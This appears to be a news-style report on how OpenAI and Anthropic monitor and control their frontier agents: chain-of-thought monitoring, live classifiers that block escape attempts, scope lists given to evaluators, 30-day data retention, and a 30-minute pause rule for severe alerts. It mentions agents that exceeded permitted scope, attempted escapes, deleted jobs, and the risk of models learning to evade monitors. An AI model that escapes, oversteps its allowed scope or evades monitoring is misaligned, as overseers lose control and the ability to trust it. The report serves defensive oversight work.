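OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the rule also covers all other tool use. Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which should make another case like the deleted jobs less likely.

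Anthropic's new live classifier for evaluations also reduces delay, because it can block an attempted escape before it happens. A similar classifier now runs in Anthropic's training environments, where the company had to design it so that it would not encourage the model to evade the new monitoring.

Anthropic now recommends that outside evaluators tell both the agent and the monitor which targets, actions and network connections the task allows. The monitor can then check whether a server is on the list instead of judging whether an attack on it would be harmful. Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable, since agents often go beyond the permitted scope when they cannot finish. This check lowers the base rate of misconduct, regardless of the monitor's detection rate.

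Some misconduct is visible only across many steps. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic plans to keep usage data for its most capable models for 30 days, because individual requests in an attack may look harmless. Anthropic says it caught several attacks made through compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests. The same applies to agents that share a message board, because the evidence is spread over several agents' records.

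For its most severe alerts, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to continue, which guards against alert fatigue. A 30-minute limit would have been fast enough in July, when there was more than a day's warning, but too slow to stop the agent that received a six-minute deadline. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically.
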